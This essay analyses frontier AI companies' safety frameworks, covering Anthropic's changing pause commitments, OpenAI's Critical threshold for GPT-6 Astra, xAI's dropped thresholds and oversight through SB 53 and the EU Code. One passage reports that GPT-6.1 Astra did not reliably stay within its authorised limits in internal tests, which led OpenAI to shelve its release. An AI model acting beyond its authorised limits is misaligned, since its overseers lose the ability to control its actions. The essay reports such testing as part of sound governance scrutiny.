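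In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took the same precaution for GPT-5 later that year, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" capability threshold in biology. Both companies treated an inconclusive result as though the model had crossed the threshold, which is the cautious choice when the threshold marks a danger.

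Anthropic (2026) says that needing to meet this standard led it to develop better software for blocking dangerous requests and replies. This is the company's account of its own policy, but the safeguards exist, and Anthropic described the condition for them before it built the model.

GPT-6 Astra is a more demanding case, because OpenAI's framework commits it to halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until safeguards are adequate. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier,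 and applying it constrained the company's work. Still, OpenAI also judged whether its own safeguards were good enough for the release that began on 3 September.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a commercially important release. It would be evidence for the value of *prior* criteria only if OpenAI had written down beforehand how often the model could exceed its authority.

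### Conditions that moved

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the required safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the pause also covered deployment.

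Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, makes delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak protections. A revision in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but did not commit it to doing so.

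Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

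Critics reply that a commitment that lapses under competition was never worth much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. A promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing harmful to the company. By its own account, Anthropic also foresaw the problem, recognising from the start that it probably could not put some of the later safeguards in place alone and hoping that governments would help in time.

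The argument about competitors may still be correct. Anthropic also published its reasons and kept the old versions online, so readers can compare the two policies and judge the change.

Anthropic already knew that one of its thresholds might be close when it relaxed what would follow from crossing them. In its public log of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

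In October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a real difficulty, because models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. But when staff choose the evidence after they have seen the model, outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision.

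In the same log, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy test named in its policy. Neither lapse was serious, but nobody could have identified them if the policy had only required "regular and appropriate testing".

Three other changes came when the company already had relevant results or gave no clear reason:

| Company | Earlier condition | Later condition | Circumstances |
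|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | A draft framework with specific capability thresholds | No such thresholds in the final version of August 2025 | Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for computer attacks |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification |
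| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help" capable groups make novel biological or chemical weapons | New wording in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern" | In April, Anthropic had conceded that many models already met the old wording if read literally |

Anthropic's revision in the last row may well be an improvement. If many existing models literally meet a threshold for weapons worse than any past pandemic, the wording is probably wrong. But Anthropic interpreted the old wording loosely while it was in force, and then changed it. A company in this position could report its verdict under both the old and new wording, as a researcher should after correcting a faulty label.

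Some thresholds can move without anyone editing them. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold as soon as a competitor releases an equally dangerous one. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider the risks of competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy its own. The argument is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is already available. But if every company reasons this way, each can lower its standards because the others have.

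### Who decides

In nearly all these frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks competitors already pose, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review if a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and people inside the company or its governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review itself and must approve the reviewers, which makes the arrangement somewhat more independent. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures,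 though not whether its conclusions were right.

Other companies have fewer checks. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Without that promise, a company could commission several evaluations and release only the favourable ones.

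### What outside rules add

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, which makes a public promise harder to ignore. But as Anterola and colleagues point out, the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a common standard. A company that promises to keep jailbreaks below 1% therefore risks a fine that a company promising "appropriate safeguards" can probably avoid. The law may discourage precise commitments, even though it would be most useful if companies made them.

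The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by making companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified requirements. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, combines sample wording with blanks for the company to fill in. It has sections on how the company determines whether a risk is acceptable and on when it expects its models to reach higher levels of risk. Rules like the Code's ensure that a company has an acceptance criterion, but the criterion can still be as lenient as xAI's.

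In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Requiring one during training would force a decision earlier than a release threshold does, which matters because a model can do harm inside the company before release. But the developer could still write the argument to fit whatever the training had produced, unless it had first stated which results would stop the run.

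A decision-maker can also approve a safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is increasingly likely, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write convincing documents. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict the effects of a change. They worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company, but haven't yet given the tests to anyone.
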